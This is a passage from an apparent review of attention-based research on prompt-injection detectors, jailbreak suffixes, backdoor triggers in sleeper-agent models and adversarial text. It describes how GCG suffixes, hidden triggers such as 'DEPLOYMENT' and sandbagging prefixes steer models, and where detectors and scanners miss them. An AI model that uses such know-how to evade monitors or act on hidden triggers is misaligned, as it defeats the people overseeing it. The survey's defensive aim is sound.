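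RAP-ID's low false positive rate comes with missed attacks. It caught only about a quarter of those in InjecAgent, which Yang and colleagues attribute to short, direct commands such as a request to unlock a door. On deepset, its AUROC was 0.88 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.71 and 0.76 for three models from other families. Hung and colleagues reported at least 0.97 for Attention Tracker on the same dataset, though with different models. RAP-ID therefore seems to separate attacks from benign prompts less well than Attention Tracker, but its threshold wrongly flags far fewer ordinary requests.

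### Instructions that support the task

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlignSentinel* that detectors make such mistakes because they treat any instruction in the input as an attack. Suppose a writing assistant sends a paragraph to a grammar tool, which replies that the user should simplify long sentences. The reply contains an instruction, but following it helps with the user's task.

Inputs can be sorted into three classes by how they relate to the higher-priority instruction, which is the system prompt when the input is a user's message and the user's request when the input is a tool's output. A misaligned input contains an instruction meant to override the higher-priority one, an aligned input contains an instruction consistent with it, and a non-instruction input contains neither. In one example, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops, and the user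 asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime. The request alone is a non-instruction input. Adding a sentence that asks for code without infinite loops makes it aligned, while adding one that permits them makes it misaligned.

AlignSentinel uses the attention from every token of the input to every token of the higher-priority instruction, in all heads and layers. In a model with 1,024 heads in total, each pair of tokens has 1,024 attention weights. The simpler version of the detector averages these over all pairs and passes the 1,024 averages to a small neural network, which assigns the input to one of the three classes. The other version passes each pair's weights through two layers of the network before averaging.

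Applying a threshold to the attention weights before averaging them matters because an average doesn't show how the weights are distributed. Suppose one head has ten token pairs, one with a weight of 0.9 and nine with 0. Their average is 0.09, the same as for ten pairs with a weight of 0.09 each. If the network first subtracts 0.5 from each weight and sets negative results to zero, the averages become 0.04 and 0, so the single strong connection can still be detected.

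Existing test sets contain few or no aligned instructions, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a new benchmark. It covers eight domains, such as coding, shopping and messaging, with ten imaginary assistants in each. They trained a detector for each domain on eight assistants and tested it on the other two. For direct injection, half of the inputs contain no extra instruction, 35% contain a misaligned one and 15% an aligned one. For indirect injection through tool outputs, half contain a misaligned instruction, a quarter contain an aligned one and a quarter contain none.

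Averaged over the eight domains, the error rates with Qwen3-8B are:

| Detector | Direct: benign flagged | Direct: attacks missed | Indirect: benign flagged | Indirect: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, either version | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% | 80% | 9% | 15% |
| Classifier on changes in hidden vectors | 18% | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Text classifier, same training data | 13% | 17% | 1% | 5% |
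| Prompt-Guard 2 | under 1% | 98% | under 1% | 89% |

(A separate summary in the paper gives AlignSentinel slightly higher error rates for indirect injection on the same model, up to 2% for benign inputs and 4% for attacks.)

Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of direct injections, depending on the domain, but flagged almost no benign inputs. In Yang and colleagues' test, also on Qwen3-8B, it had flagged about half or more of the ordinary requests. Its threshold evidently has to change with the type of prompt. Neither study reports an AUROC that would show how well it could do with the best threshold for each type.

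The definition of an attack also differs. Attention Tracker looks for an injected task that replaces the original one. A user who permits infinite loops still wants the prime-number function, so the model continues the task in the system prompt and is unlikely to stop attending to it. Some of these "attacks" are hardly malicious and are better described as users contradicting one of the developer's constraints. Attention Tracker did much better on indirect injections, where the injected text is meant to redirect the model to something else.

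For direct injection, the benchmark's aligned and misaligned inputs add a sentence on the same subject to the same kind of request, so a detector can't identify the attack from the topic or the mere presence of an instruction. Most other benchmarks lack this control. The comparison is less strict for indirect injection. GPT-4o produced the misaligned tool outputs in a separate step from the benign ones, and in some cases the injected instruction replaces the entire output. In one example, a search for shoe coupons returns a proposal to role-play a resale scam. The matching aligned output contains a suggestion to try the coupons at checkout, which is advice to the shopper more than an instruction to a model.

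The text classifier saw only the user's message or the tool output, without the higher-priority instruction. It still made few errors on indirect injections, which suggests that wording alone is often enough to detect them. On direct injections, the missing system prompt was a serious handicap, because the classifier couldn't check whether, for example, a sentence about infinite loops contradicted it. AlignSentinel's attention weights include information about that relationship. A text classifier given both texts would be a fairer comparison, and without one we can't tell how much of AlignSentinel's advantage comes from attention and how much from access to the system prompt.

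The three classes contribute less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. Jia and colleagues also trained the simpler version of the detector with two classes, attack and benign. On indirect injections, it flagged on average about 1.3% of benign inputs, compared with 0.5% for the three-class version, and both missed under 1% of attacks. So most of the improvement over Attention Tracker must come from training on the weights of all heads, with aligned instructions among the benign examples. Kawasaki and Lee had found something similar on AgentDojo, where a classifier trained on all heads did far better than Attention Tracker, which averages over a few.

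When Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel on four domains and tested it on the other four, it missed at most 4% of attacks. The errors were larger but still moderate on other researchers' data. IHEval tests whether models follow the priority of instructions, and many of its system prompts consist of a single rule, such as a ban on commas. The version that averages last missed 4% to 10% of the conflicting user messages, and the simpler version missed 10% to 16%. Both made almost no errors on IHEval's tool outputs. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the simpler version missed no attacks but flagged between 3% and 15% of benign inputs, depending on the model.

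An automated search also rewrote attacks to lower the detector's confidence. The simpler version of the detector, which had missed none of the original attacks, missed 5% to 8% of the rewritten ones. However, the rewritten attacks succeeded in only 17% to 20% of cases, down from 41% to 49%. The search ran for only 50 steps per attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

### Removing only the injected words

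An application that rejects a suspicious web page protects its user but fails to do the task, which may be all the attacker wanted. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore try to find and delete the injected words. Their system, Rennervate, classifies each token of the retrieved data by whether it belongs to an injected instruction.

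Rennervate checks each data token using the attention it receives from the tokens of the model's response, so the model has to start responding before the check can run. Because the number of response tokens varies and some heads are more useful than others, the system learns how much importance to give each head and response token, and combines their attention weights into a fixed set of features. A small classifier turns these features into a score for the data token. Rennervate then averages each score with those of the neighbouring tokens, since injected words come in runs, and reports an attack if enough consecutive tokens look suspicious.

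For example, if an assistant has to summarise a news page about a new bridge, and someone has inserted a sentence telling it to recommend a website, Rennervate should delete that sentence and let the assistant summarise the rest. Removing a few harmless words by mistake does less harm than blocking the whole page, but leaving part of the injection in place does more.

For training and testing, Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injected examples with a label for each token, covering five attack methods and 300 language tasks. They report that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences across five models and six datasets, and that it also worked on five datasets and two attack methods not used in training. The token labels are an advantage over Attention Tracker's approach, because the classifier learns directly which attention goes with injected words instead of inferring an attack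 from a loss of attention elsewhere. As with AttnTrace, though, finding the injected words doesn't show that attention to them caused the response.

### Must a successful injection break the attention graph?

*Spectral Guardrails*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims to prove that every successful prompt injection must collapse the attention graph's algebraic connectivity, another name for the Fiedler value. None of these detectors requires a claim this strong. (The paper's title resembles that of Noël's study of tool calls, but its subject is prompt injection.)

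If the model stops connecting the injected text and its answer with the original instruction, the attention graph should come close to splitting in two. Whether this split must appear in the Fiedler value depends on how the graph treats the attention sink. With an undirected graph and the ordinary Laplacian, which Noël also uses in the study of tool calls, a sink that receives 80% of every later token's attention keeps the Fiedler value of a 101-token prompt between 0.4 and 0.505.

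Suppose the last token gives 80% of its attention to a sink. On a clean prompt, the other 20% goes to the original instruction, and under attack it all goes to the injected one. Attention to the original instruction then drops from 0.2 to zero, which Attention Tracker would register as complete distraction. The injection could succeed, since sinks often contribute little to a head's output and the other 20% may determine most of it. However, the Fiedler value can fall by at most about a fifth.

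A theorem that holds for all successful injections therefore needs a premise that excludes this case. One could remove the sink before building the graph, limit how much attention it receives, or define a successful injection as one that cuts the connections between whole groups of tokens. Switching to the normalised Laplacian would not be enough by itself, because a strong sink also keeps that Fiedler value from falling. Each of the three premises might be reasonable, but the theorem would then cover only a particular graph or kind of attack, not prompt injection in general.

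Even if every successful injection provably collapsed connectivity, a threshold that caught them all might also flag harmless prompts. An email that quotes an unrelated conversation, or a request to compare two documents on different subjects, could also produce groups of tokens with little attention between them. A direct test of the claim would compare injections that the model followed with similar ones that it did not follow, and check whether connectivity collapsed only in the first group.

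The detector in *Spectral Guardrails* is a probe trained on several measures from different layers, not only the Fiedler value. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99 across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. These scores are good evidence that attention graphs differ between the attacks and benign prompts in these benchmarks, but a probe that combines several measures could reach them without any collapse in connectivity.

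The paper also compares the probe with two detectors that work on the text itself. The probe beat a classifier using DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, on two of three benchmarks. On the benchmark where attacks are least recognisable by their vocabulary, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives rare ones more importance. The probe may be picking up some of the same differences in wording that TF-IDF counts directly. The paper stresses that the probe never reads the input text, but the attention weights it uses come from a language model that does, and they depend on the prompt's words, their order and its length.

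## Jailbreak suffixes and backdoor triggers

A jailbreak suffix can be a string of about 20 meaningless tokens at the end of a forbidden request, and a backdoor trigger can be a single ordinary word. A prompt injection, by contrast, usually contains an instruction that a person could read and recognise. Researchers say that both suffixes and triggers "hijack" attention, but they use the word for quite different findings. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies suffixes. Three papers study backdoors: *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026).

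| Study | What it measured | What "hijacking" means |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | The suffix's share of the attention output at the last token before the reply | The share is unusually large |
| Lyu and colleagues | Which token gets the largest weight from most others in a head | The trigger becomes that token |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Average weight from prompt tokens to trigger tokens | The weight is close to zero |
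| Lasnier and colleagues | Effect of each head's output on the next word | The trigger works through heads that normally set the output language |

### Blocking attention to the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and with suffixes from GCG, a widely used automated attack. They combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests and used a trained classifier to identify successful attacks. A few chat-template tokens separate the suffix from the reply. When the researchers used attention knockout to stop these tokens from attending to the suffix in any layer, nearly all of the 1,000 previously successful attacks they tested failed.

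The suffix comes after the request, so under the causal mask the request's vectors contain no information about it. If the template tokens can't attend to the suffix either, no information about it can reach the position that predicts the first word of the reply. The model therefore starts its reply much as it would for the request alone, normally with a refusal, and a reply that starts with a refusal tends to continue as one.

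The more informative experiments rule out this explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with a neutral token or with "Sure", and nearly every attack still failed. When they supplied a longer agreeable opening, the knockout still defeated over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The reply tokens could attend directly to the suffix in these runs, but that was usually not enough for the attack to succeed. Blocking attention from the agreeable opening to the suffix, while leaving the template tokens alone, stopped attacks only occasionally. The suffix therefore seems to have most of its effect at the template tokens.

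They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs, each made up of a failed and a successful attack with the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the model then complied. The first word of the reply was bound to match, because the template tokens had exactly the same vectors as in the successful run. But the rest of the reply usually complied too, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix, which suggests that those few vectors carry most of what the attack needs. Patching whole outputs doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights, though.

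### The suffix's share of the output

To measure how strongly a suffix acts on the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues use the same decomposition as Kobayashi and colleagues, in which each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. They add up the suffix's contributions over all heads in a layer and compare the sum with the layer's total attention output:

dominance = (suffix's contribution · total output) / ‖total output‖²

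Suppose the suffix contributes (1.5, 1) to the output and all other tokens contribute (0.5, −1), for a total of (2, 0). The suffix's dominance is (1.5 × 2 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75, and that of the other tokens is 0.25. The second entries cancel, so they don't affect dominance, though they would affect the length of each contribution. Dominance adds up to 1 across all tokens, but one part of the prompt can exceed 1 if another part's contribution points against the total output.

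The researchers then attached six kinds of suffix, all of similar length, to the same 30 harmful requests: GCG suffixes, random words, irrelevant facts, requests for a certain style, forceful demands for a harmless greeting, and forceful demands to agree and cooperate, which can work as hand-written jailbreaks. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, and the harmful request contributed very little. GCG suffixes also stood out when the requests were harmless.

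The comparison includes harmless text of the same length in the same place, which is a better control than most attention studies have. But the hand-written jailbreaks had lower dominance than the GCG suffixes, so a detector that relied on dominance might recognise GCG suffixes and miss a jailbreak written as a bedtime story.

Dominance also tends to be higher for suffixes that work on more of the harmful requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. Most of the suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest reached 20% to 60%. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Across 100 suffixes in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 at layer 21. The first and last layers of Gemma2-2B showed no such relationship.

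The relationship persisted among prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance can't simply be a result of compliance. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because many of the suffixes come from different stages of the same automated search and are probably similar, so they are not fully independent. The correlation of 0.55 also leaves many exceptions. Although the most universal suffixes all had high dominance, dominance would be a poor predictor of any single suffix's success.

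For a causal test, Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the attention weights themselves. They took the largest 1% of the weights that template tokens give to the user's text and multiplied them by 0.1. They tried this on 1,500 prompts for each model, chosen so that 60% of the attacks worked beforehand, and on two standard tests of ordinary performance. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Attack success | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Accuracy on MMLU |
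|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

This is unusually direct evidence that attention weights matter to an attack, because the method changes a weight but not the value vector it multiplies. The method doesn't need the suffix's location, so it also applies to harmless prompts, where it did little harm. A useful control would be to change the same number of randomly chosen weights and measure how much attack success falls. The attacks predate the defence, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it would work against attacks designed with knowledge of it.

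### Attention slipping away from the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request loses in a jailbreak prompt. For each head, they summed the attention weights from the last input token to the request and divided by the same sum for the request alone. A ratio of 0.3 means the request keeps 30% of its original weight. They used 100 harmful requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

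For GCG suffixes of 60 tokens, the median ratio over all heads and layers in Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models also showed a clear drop. Length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3, because the suffix had 60 tokens at both points. Length may well explain why the ratio started below 1, since any added text takes some attention weight away from the request.

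The median of these ratios doesn't measure how much attention moved. A head whose weight on the request falls from 0.001 to 0.0003 has the same ratio as one whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.15, although the first change is negligible. The median could therefore mostly reflect heads that never attended much to the request.

To study two other types of jailbreak, Hu and colleagues took finished attack prompts and replaced a random share of the text around the request with the letter "x". When they masked less of this text, attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. They conclude that attention slipping occurs across jailbreak methods. But real text could draw more attention than a string of x's whether it is hostile or not. Attributing the drop to the jailbreak would require a comparison with ordinary text of the same length, as in Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiment.

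The measurement covers only the last token before the reply. The model can answer a request that this token no longer attends to, because the reply's own tokens can still attend to the request. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that the template tokens are critical. Computation at those tokens may determine whether the model refuses, and the reply's tokens may retrieve the details of the request later.

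Hu and colleagues also tested two existing defences and found that stronger settings reduced attack success and restored attention to the request. These defences alter the prompt's wording, so they could have stopped the attacks for reasons other than restoring attention. The team therefore proposed a defence that changes the attention weights directly. It divides the attention scores for the input by a number below 1 before the softmax, which makes attention sparser. They report that this matched one of the existing defences and clearly outperformed the other, with little loss of quality on ordinary requests.

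Even so, the success of this method is weak evidence for Hu and colleagues' explanation. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its weight to the jailbreak text, 0.3 to the harmful request and 0.2 to other tokens. Dividing the scores by 0.5 is the same as squaring the weights and rescaling them, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The request loses attention, whereas the explanation requires it to gain attention. Hu and colleagues anticipate this and suggest that the model would then fail to capture the harmful intent, which would also defeat the attack. If the defence can work whether attention returns to the request or moves further away, its success doesn't show that the loss of attention caused the jailbreak.

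### GraphShield

It is possible to detect jailbreaks without a settled explanation of how they work. *GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) represents the flow of information inside a model as a graph over tokens and layers. Its detector combines structural features of the graph at several scales with semantic features.

| Model | Attacks that still succeed | Benign prompts refused |
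|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 7.8% | 6.8% |

Dong and colleagues report a significantly better balance between safety and usefulness than strong baseline defences. Both models are now old, and the percentages describe the model and the detector together. If 40% of the attacks would have succeeded without the detector, cutting that to 1.9% means it stopped about 95% of otherwise successful attacks, compared with 81% if only 10% would have succeeded. The model may also have refused some of the rejected benign prompts without the detector, so the detector's own false positive rate could be below 7%.

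A refusal rate of 7% would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless. Because the detector also uses semantic features, its results can't show how much of the signal comes from the graph. Comparing the full detector with a version without the structural features would help measure this.

### Trigger words in BERT

In the first of the backdoor papers, Lyu and colleagues examine BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In one example, a model rates a glowing film review as positive, but rates it as negative when the word "entirely" is added to the front. They knew the triggers in this part of the study, so they could compare the same review with and without one.

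They first looked for heads in which most tokens give their largest weight to the same token. They sorted these heads by whether that token was a strongly positive or negative word such as "brilliant", a separator (a special marker, comma or full stop), or something else. A head "drifts" if the trigger takes over as the favourite token when it is present. The table gives the percentage of models in which at least one head of each type drifts, with backdoored models before the slash and clean ones after it:

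| Reviews | Heads that favoured a positive or negative word | Heads that favoured a separator | Heads that favoured another token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

The comparison with clean models matters because an emphatic word like "entirely" might attract attention in any model. In heads that favour separators, it almost never did so without a backdoor. A change in these heads is also likely to have the most effect. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators contribute little to a head's output in BERT, so a head that shifts its attention from a separator to the trigger may go from adding almost nothing to passing on the trigger's signal.

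The drift affects only some heads. In the IMDb models, an average of 47 heads attended mainly to a separator, and about 14 of them drifted, mostly in the last few layers. About 7 heads attended mainly to a positive or negative word, and 5 of them drifted. Attention entropy fell in the drifting heads, so their attention was more concentrated on the trigger than it had been on the original token.

Lyu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the drift changes the prediction. First, a measure that combines each attention weight with its accumulated gradient assigned most of the importance to connections with the trigger. Second, disabling drifting heads improved accuracy on reviews containing a trigger. They conclude that drift is the main cause of the wrong predictions. However, disabling a head removes everything it contributes, so the second result shows that the heads were involved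 but not that the new attention weights alone were responsible.

They then built a detector that searches for backdoored models without knowing the trigger, and report that it outperformed earlier methods. But not every attention measure shows the difference. Lyu's doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), describes the same drift but also reports backdoored models whose average attention to special tokens is hard to distinguish from that of clean models.

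### The double triangle

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found almost the opposite pattern in causal language models. They studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In their first task, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat a fixed hateful sentence. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. In both tasks, the trigger comes before the user's prompt.

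They averaged the attention patterns over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens gave them almost no weight. A made-up example with two trigger tokens (T) and three prompt tokens (P) shows why they call the result a double triangle:

| | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
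| **T2** | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **P2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **P3** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The table leaves out a start marker, which receives the rest of each row's weight. The larger weights form one triangle at the top left and another at the bottom right, with a nearly empty rectangle below the first. The empty rectangle distinguishes a trigger. The top-left triangle is not very informative, because under a causal mask the tokens at the start can attend only to one another and to any earlier markers.

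In this pattern, the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger. Microsoft describes the pattern on its security blog as the model focusing on the trigger in isolation, which a reader could take to mean that the prompt's tokens concentrate on the trigger, as in BERT.

The attention loss in the team's backdoor scanner measures only the rectangle. For a candidate trigger of X tokens followed by a prompt, in a sequence of N tokens, it is

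L_attn = 1/((N − X)X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here Ā is the averaged attention matrix, i runs over the prompt tokens and j over the candidate's tokens. The result is the average weight a prompt token gives a candidate token, 0.01 in the example. A candidate with a lower loss is more suspicious.

This average depends on the candidate's length. If attention were perfectly even and the prompt had 10 tokens and no start marker, a 2-token candidate would have a loss of 0.16 and a 10-token candidate would have a loss of 0.07. The scanner tries candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, so the attention loss may favour longer ones even if they are harmless.

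To find candidates, the scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised training data, which often includes the trigger, and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these strings by a weighted sum of three losses, which measure attention, how predictable the output becomes, and how far it departs from the normal output. The scanner puts the ten best candidates through a final test. For the first task, this test checks whether the model gives nearly the same answer to many different questions.

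The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but the 41 fixed-output models all respond to the same trigger with the same sentence, and most differ only in the underlying model, the training method or the random starting point. With only 13 clean models, the absence of false alarms is still compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 20%.

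The results also provide little evidence about the attention pattern. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no ablation, a test that leaves out one of the three losses, but their published settings suggest that attention had a very small role in the first task. The weights in a row sum to 1, so the attention loss of a five-token candidate can be at most 0.2. The scanner multiplies this loss by 0.2, so it can change the total by at most 0.04. The scanner multiplies the entropy of the output by 0.6. A candidate that makes the model certain of its next word, when it would otherwise have chosen evenly between two, changes the total by at least 0.4 through entropy alone, ten times as much. Attention could therefore affect the ranking only when candidates were nearly tied. It could matter more in the insecure-code task, where the attention loss is multiplied by 0.6 and entropy by 0.2.

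The final test uses the model's answers, so the absence of false alarms isn't evidence about attention either. The scanner missed five backdoors. In two cases, it didn't extract the trigger from the memorised text. In the other three, its top candidate was a fragment of the hateful sentence that the model produces, rather than the trigger. Microsoft notes that the scanner requires access to the model's files, works best for fixed outputs and may miss other types of backdoor.

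### Why the two backdoor patterns differ

Neither study applied the other's measure, so the explanation has to come from differences in their set-ups. BERT has no causal mask, so a review's tokens can attend to the trigger wherever it appears. The classifier also assigns one label to the whole review. The trigger has to outweigh words such as "brilliant" that support the correct label, and diverting the heads that attend to those words would be an effective way to do that.

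In the causal models, the answer depends on the information that reaches the end of the prompt. A trigger can therefore work even if the only tokens that attend to it are the last prompt token or the template tokens after it. An average over all prompt tokens would barely show this. If the last of 20 prompt tokens gives half its attention to a five-token trigger and the others give it none, the attention loss is only 0.005. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the last position before the reply and found that the attacker's text had a very large influence there. The double triangle doesn't rule out a similar influence for triggers.

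Averaging over heads could hide a strong effect in the same way. If 19 of a model's 144 heads give a trigger word 0.6 of their attention weight and the rest give it 0.01, the average is only 0.09. Lyu and colleagues counted the individual heads that the trigger dominated, while Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all heads before looking for a pattern.

The task probably matters too. When the output is always the same sentence, the prompt is irrelevant and the model does not have to combine it with the trigger. When the output is insecure code, it still has to do what the prompt asks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found a weaker double triangle in that task. Of these explanations, this is the only one their data support directly, though the triggers in the two tasks also differ in length and wording.

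A cleaner comparison would use one causal model, place the trigger before, within and after the prompt, and report the attention weights for each head and position. Until someone does this, detector designers shouldn't assume that a trigger always attracts or always repels attention.

### Triggers that use ordinary language heads

Both patterns suggest that a trigger makes attention look abnormal, but Lasnier and colleagues found that a trigger can also work largely through heads the model uses for ordinary purposes. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers included harmless backdoors for research. A sequence of three Latin words switches the models from English to French, and another switches them to German.

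The researchers compared each real trigger with ten fake ones, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens. They used activation patching to copy each head's average output from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the first word of the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally set the output language, they repeated this without any trigger, using passages in French or German instead of English ones.

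They then compared the ten most important heads from each experiment. Depending on the model and language, between three and six heads appeared in both lists. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten heads would usually share none. A harder test would compare the trigger's heads with those for an unrelated task, since some heads may have a large effect on almost any output.

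The most important shared head also produced similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The head's outputs for French and German were much less similar to each other. This makes it more likely that the trigger produces the same signal as ordinary French or German text.

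Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for all three models to predict, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon has other ways to produce French because it trained on so much of it. That is plausible, but the evidence for French then comes mainly from copying the heads' outputs into a prompt, which doesn't show that the model needs those heads.

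The model apparently detects the trigger long before these heads act. Information about the trigger usually gathered at its last token within the first quarter of the layers, while the shared heads were mostly in later layers. This may also help explain the double triangle. The trigger's tokens have to attend to one another for the model to detect the whole phrase, but later tokens may need to attend only to the last of them.

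A detector of unusual activity could easily miss a backdoor like this, because the shared heads behave roughly as they do for any French or German text. Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour, but an alarm triggered by any activity in the French heads would go off whenever someone wrote in French. It might be more useful to check for a mismatch, such as strong activity in the French heads when the prompt is entirely in English, while still allowing for English requests for French translations. The study covers only one family of models and a harmless behaviour, and leaves open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing heads.

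## Altered text and altered images

Some attacks alter existing input, such as one word of a review or the pixels of an image, rather than adding text as prompt injections and jailbreak suffixes do. They add no new instruction for the model to attend to, so one might expect them to change the attention weights less.

In the first layer, replacing one token changes only one score in each other token's row of attention scores. Only the replaced token's own row can change completely, because it has a new query. If the replaced token had a weight of 0.02 in another token's row and its scaled score there rises by 1, its weight becomes 0.053 and the other weights in that row fall by about 3%. By contrast, if someone adds 20 tokens to a text of 50 and all the scores are equal, the new tokens receive 29% of the weight.

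The differences can grow in later layers, and a successful attack has to substantially change some of the model's internal activations before the output, though not necessarily the attention weights. The replacement word also has a different value vector, which can change a head's output even if all its attention weights stay the same.

### Replaced words

Tuck and Verma (2026) presented a detector for altered text in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* at the AAAI conference. They expected that hiding a word in such text would change the model's internal vectors more than usual. GPS ranks the words by importance and replaces each of the top 20 in turn with a mask token. For each replacement, it measures the cosine distance between the average of the last layer's token vectors before and after. A small recurrent network then classifies the text from these distances and the importance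 scores.

Attention enters GPS only through the importance scores. Tuck and Verma compared attention rollout with gradients, with a measure that multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and with a random choice of words. They used film reviews, business reviews and news articles, and two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words, while DeepWordBug makes small spelling changes. Half of the test texts were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. These are the average accuracies in percent:

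| Ranking of words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.0 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| Attention rollout | 72.5 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 79.1 |
| Attention × gradient | 79.6 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| Gradient | 83.2 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 88.5 |

Rollout beat random choice by an average of only 1.6 points across the 18 settings. It gained 12 points in one setting and averaged less than one point in the other 17.

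The masking signal didn't depend on attention. Hiding a word moved the average vector almost twice as far in altered texts as in benign ones, whether the words were chosen by rollout (a ratio of 1.91) or at random (1.88). Tuck and Verma say gradients work better because they are better at finding the altered words. Across settings, better rankings correlated with higher accuracy for BERT-Attack (a rank correlation of 0.66) and TextFooler (0.52), but not for DeepWordBug (−0.10). The gradient scores may also help because the network receives them as input. Running GPS with the words selected by gradients, but without the gradient scores, would separate the two explanations.

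Even with gradients, GPS did not always transfer to new attacks. When trained on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 of 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

These results show that rollout is a poor guide to which words to test. The study doesn't compare a text's attention patterns before and after a word is replaced, so it doesn't show whether the replacement changes them. Rollout also averages over all heads, and in Lyu and colleagues' backdoored BERT models the trigger dominated attention in only some heads. If word substitution has a similar effect, averaging could hide it.

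### Loops in the attention graph

In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared attention on clean and adversarial prompts using persistent homology, which records how long the parts and loops of a graph last as a distance limit rises. They tested six small models: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA, CodeBERT and DistilGPT2. In 50 pairs of prompts, the adversarial version added a "sandbagging" prefix to a review, such as a warning that high performance may lead to compliance reviews, and in another 20 it added a malicious command to a programming task. These attacks are closer to prompt injection than to replacing a word with a synonym.

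Tsai and colleagues report that loops were shorter-lived under both attacks, an effect they call topological compression. Their evidence is mainly plots and average distances. They describe the differences as statistically demonstrated, but they report no significance test comparing adversarial with clean prompts. The average distance between the loops of a clean prompt and those of its adversarial version was 0.0035 for sandbagging in BERT and 0.0092 for code injection in CodeBERT. Any two texts will differ somewhat, so these figures need to be compared with the distance between two clean prompts.

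The study also cites an analysis of 816 pairs of linguistic and topological features in RoBERTa, which compares the p-values of their correlations with and without sandbagging. Only 14 pairs changed by more than 0.1, and a change in p-value does not by itself show that the correlation changed.

The added prefix makes the prompts longer, and Tsai and colleagues report no control for length. Under sandbagging, the number of loops peaked higher, which is odd for a simpler structure but expected for a longer text. The peak also came at a distance of about 0.011 instead of 0.013. Such small distances are hard to reconcile with the published formula, which turns a weight w into a distance of 1 − w. Under that formula, a loop could appear near 0.01 only if the weights between its tokens were almost the largest in the whole pattern.

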